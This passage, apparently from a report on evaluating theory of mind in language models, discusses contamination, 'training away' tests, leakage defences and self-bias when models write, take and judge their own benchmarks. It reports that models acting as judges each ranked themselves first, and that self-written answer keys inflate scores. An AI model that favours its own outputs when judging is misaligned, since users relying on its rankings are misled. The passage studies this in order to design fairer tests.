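| Hi-ToM, a successor to ToMi with more deeply nested beliefs | 30% → 59% | 67.8% → 65.3% |
| BigToM | 75% → 81% | 86.0% → 89.8% |
| FANToM | 0.3% → 0.2% | 66.0% → 76.0% |

Srishty and colleagues compare their 76% on FANToM with the 0.2% of Sclar and colleagues' trained model. This is misleading, because Llama-3.1-8B already scores 66% in their table without the training, so the relevant gain is about ten points. Sclar and colleagues' untrained model scores only 0.3%, so the two teams almost certainly scored FANToM differently. Sclar and colleagues may, for example, have required a model to answer every question about a conversation correctly.

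Even the ten-point gain is uncertain. The FANToM scores that Srishty and colleagues measured are all multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit a sample of 200 questions. With a sample of that size, the margin of error on the gain would be about nine points.

One of two possible readings of the results is that the models learned to keep track of who believes what. Sclar and colleagues found that ExploreToM training helped on four of the five theory-of-mind tests they tried, and that the trained model could also handle ExploreToM stories with more people and actions than any it had trained on. Training on stories that required no theory of mind helped much less on ToMi, so practice with the format alone wasn't enough.

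On the second reading, the models learned a format and the answers that usually go with it. ExploreToM's language includes all three of ToMi's kinds of action, and the gains were largest on ToMi and its successor, smaller on BigToM's prose and absent on FANToM's conversations. Sclar and colleagues attribute the last result to length, because FANToM's conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the training texts had at most 300. They may be right, but then the FANToM result doesn't favor either reading. OSCToM's results also fit the first reading poorly. Its training stories have up to four layers of belief, yet accuracy on Hi-ToM, which tests nested beliefs, fell slightly.

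A transfer test could show whether training on ToMi teaches a model something general or mostly the format. Researchers would retell ToMi stories as short text messages between flatmates, keeping the characters' beliefs the same and the length under 300 tokens. If training raised accuracy by 27 points on ToMi and 25 on the messages, the model would have learned something general. If accuracy on the messages rose by only 3 points, the model would have mostly learned the format. The researchers would also keep ToMi's format but reverse the correct answer, perhaps by having Carter phone Abigail about the potato. A model that had learned only the usual answer should do worse on those stories after training.

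*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes training a model on an evaluation's material as "training away" the test, and includes worked examples in the prompt. This can make a single model appear to have improved, while other contamination can make one model look better than another. The paper argues that writing new items can't solve this problem. If a developer fixes a published weakness by training on similar stories, new items from the same generator will probably show the improvement too, whether or not the model's social reasoning has improved.

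### Secret seeds, fresh items or a public generator?

| Exposure | Secret seeds | Fresh items for each test | Public generator, no published items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact item | Removed until the items leak | Removed | Removed if each tester generates new items |
| Seed | Removed | Remains | Remains |
| Template | Removed only if the structure is new too | Remains | Remains, and becomes easier to learn |
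| Training on the generator | Harder | Possible if the generator is public | Easy |

Secret seeds give the widest protection, but they prevent outsiders from checking the answer keys. This is a serious drawback for hinting and action prediction items, whose keys are often open to dispute. The builder could show the items to a few independent reviewers who agree not to share them. Seeds may not stay secret for long, because testing a company's model over the internet sends the items to the company. CogToM's seeds weren't secret, since many came from published psychological tests and some of its scenes were already in ToMBench.

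Generating new items works best when a program computes the answer key. Sclar and colleagues argue that ExploreToM resists leaks because it can produce new hard stories for any model. A new batch of stories requires little more than computing time. A new batch of hints, however, would need new readers to check every item before anyone could trust the scores. Batches also differ in difficulty, so some models that took earlier batches should take each new one.

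Publishing the generator instead of the items lets anyone repeat a test without reusing its stories. It also gives developers unlimited training data, and Sclar and colleagues offer ExploreToM for that purpose. Training models on it is legitimate, but it changes what ToMi and similar tests measure. A sensible compromise would be to publish one generator and keep private a smaller set of human-written items that test the same reasoning in another format. If a model's score rose on the public format but not on the private one, that would suggest the model had learned the format rather than the reasoning.

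### Measuring self-bias

None of these defences helps if the model taking the test also wrote it. Self-bias is the advantage a model has on a benchmark it generated, compared with its results on benchmarks from other sources. A high score on its own items isn't enough to show self-bias, because the items may be easy for every model.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare each model with a group of reference models:

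B = (own score / average score on the model's own test) − (own score / average score on a human-written test)

Suppose a model and the reference group both score 80% on the human-written test, so the second ratio is 1.00. On its own test, the model scores 77% and the group averages 70%, for a ratio of 1.10. The self-bias is 0.10, even though the model scores three points lower on its own test than on the human-written one.

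Yuan and colleagues had seven models write and take tests of mathematics and language understanding, and compared the results with those on two established benchmarks. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Some models seemed to do badly on all the generated tests, including those written by other models, because seeing the established benchmarks in training had inflated their scores on them. Contamination can thus hide self-bias by raising the baseline score.

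The researchers then varied one ingredient at a time to look for causes:

| Possible cause | How they isolated it | Bias in mathematics | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's style of writing | The model rewords human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Its choice of topics | The model's questions, with new wording and answers from o3-mini in place of people | 0.025 | 0.008 |
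| Its wrong answer keys | Human-written questions with the model's answers as the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The effects add up to more than the total, so they overlap somewhat, but wrong answer keys clearly matter most. If a model makes the same mistake when writing the key and when taking the test, its wrong answer is marked correct. Suppose 10% of keys are wrong, the model that wrote them repeats its error on 80% of those items, and another model chooses the same wrong answer on 30%. The first model gains an advantage of 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.30), or five percentage points. If people corrected nine out of ten wrong keys, the advantage would fall to half a point.

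Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to have several models pool their ideas for topics, reword one another's questions and see one another's answers before settling on an answer key. A final step gives more weight to tests whose results agree with the combined benchmark. The method reduced self-bias to nearly zero and raised the correlation with results on human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. It can't correct a mistake that all the models share, so if they all misread the same hint, they would agree on the wrong key.

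### When models also judge

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation, mainly from languages with little written material, such as Bemba and Aymara. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language pair and translated all three models' texts. Xu and colleagues measured self-bias as the rank a model gave itself minus the average rank the other two gave it, so a negative number means the model favoured itself.

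| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts, and an independent program scores the translations | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writes the texts and judges the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When the models also served as judges, each ranked itself first on average, so a customer relying on any one of them would have chosen that same model. The only exception to this bias in the detailed results was Gemini on Kurdish, where it showed almost none.

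Repetition seems to be part of the cause. Each model's texts resembled one another, even on unrelated topics, more than they resembled the other two models' texts. Some texts, including 22.3% of Gemini's, broke down into the same phrases repeated many times, and models translated their own broken texts better than the other models did. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The researchers recommend writing tests in languages that the model knows well. They also find that a leading model can still rank much weaker ones reliably.

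Their other explanation applies more directly to social reasoning. When a model had to write each text together with a reference translation, the texts became easier to translate, apparently because the model avoided writing texts it couldn't translate well. A model that writes a hint together with its answer might likewise avoid hints it doesn't understand. Human reviewers wouldn't notice the missing items, because they only see the ones that were written.

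### A second author for BigToM

Gandhi and colleagues faced this objection early, because the March 2023 version of GPT-4 both wrote the sentences for BigToM and took the test. They replied that writing and answering demand different abilities, since the writer knows every fact and only has to say what follows, while the test-taker has to infer a fact the story leaves out. They also pointed out that GPT-4 didn't get a perfect score, but an imperfect score can still be inflated.

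Their better evidence is an experiment. They had Claude 2 (2023) fill in 30 new templates, then compared both models on both sets:

| Model | Items by GPT-4 | Items by Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 86.1% | 85.8% |
| Claude 2 (2023) | 70.8% | 67.5% |

GPT-4 led Claude 2 by 15.3 points on its own items and by 18.3 on Claude 2's, whereas self-bias would give it a larger lead on its own. Claude 2 also did worse on its own items than on GPT-4's. If we apply Yuan and colleagues' measure, treating the two models as the reference group and the rival's test as the neutral one, both have a self-bias of about −0.02. Thirty templates are too few to rule out a bias of a few points, but one as large as that found in mathematics looks unlikely.

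BigToM's method may have helped. Because a program assembled the stories, GPT-4 had less freedom to avoid difficult items. It also had fewer chances to mark the wrong answer as correct, because the condition determined which of its two answers was right.

### What about CogToM?

CogToM gave GPT-5.1 more control, having it write whole items, propose their keys and then take the test. Qwen3 models (2025) still matched or beat it. This rules out a self-bias large enough to put GPT-5.1 ahead of every other model, but not a smaller one. For example, if a Qwen3 model would lead GPT-5.1 by five points on neutral items but only ties with it on CogToM, GPT-5.1 has gained five points without coming first. The Qwen3 models may also have had an advantage, since their developer is Chinese and the items were originally in Chinese.

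Several features of CogToM should limit the bias. The items are multiple choice, so no model judged the answers. They are in Chinese and English, which GPT-5.1 writes fluently. Most importantly, people reviewed the keys, which addresses the largest cause of bias that Yuan and colleagues found. This protection is weakest for hinting and action prediction, where two options can both be defensible. Reviewers may then reasonably keep the answer that GPT-5.1 proposed, and GPT-5.1 is likely to choose it again when it takes the test.

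Tong and colleagues could estimate the remaining self-bias without generating new items, by using the example groups that people wrote for each task. For example, if GPT-5.1 scored five points below Qwen3-Max on the human-written groups but matched it on the generated ones, the five-point difference would be an estimate of self-bias. The human-written groups may differ in difficulty, but that would matter only if it affected the two models differently. A stronger test would repeat Gandhi and colleagues' design, with a model from another company generating items from the same prompts.

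The simplest remedy is to leave the model that wrote the test material out of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) wrote the reference answers for OmniToM, so Bawatneh and colleagues didn't score that model. When they tried Mistral Large as an alternative writer, they left out both Mistral models, which is sensible because models from one company may share habits. The drawback is that test builders usually want the best available model to write the material, and readers usually want to see that model in the ranking.

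A test builder can avoid self-bias by having several models write items and comparing any two models only on items that neither wrote. If five models each wrote 20 hinting items, any two could be compared on the other 60. This requires recording which model wrote each item, which is easy at the time but hard to reconstruct later. Chan and colleagues had GPT-4o (2024), DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) write cues for MuSeToM, and people decided what each cue justified. All three models also took the test, but the published averages don't separate each model's results on its own cues from its results on the rest.
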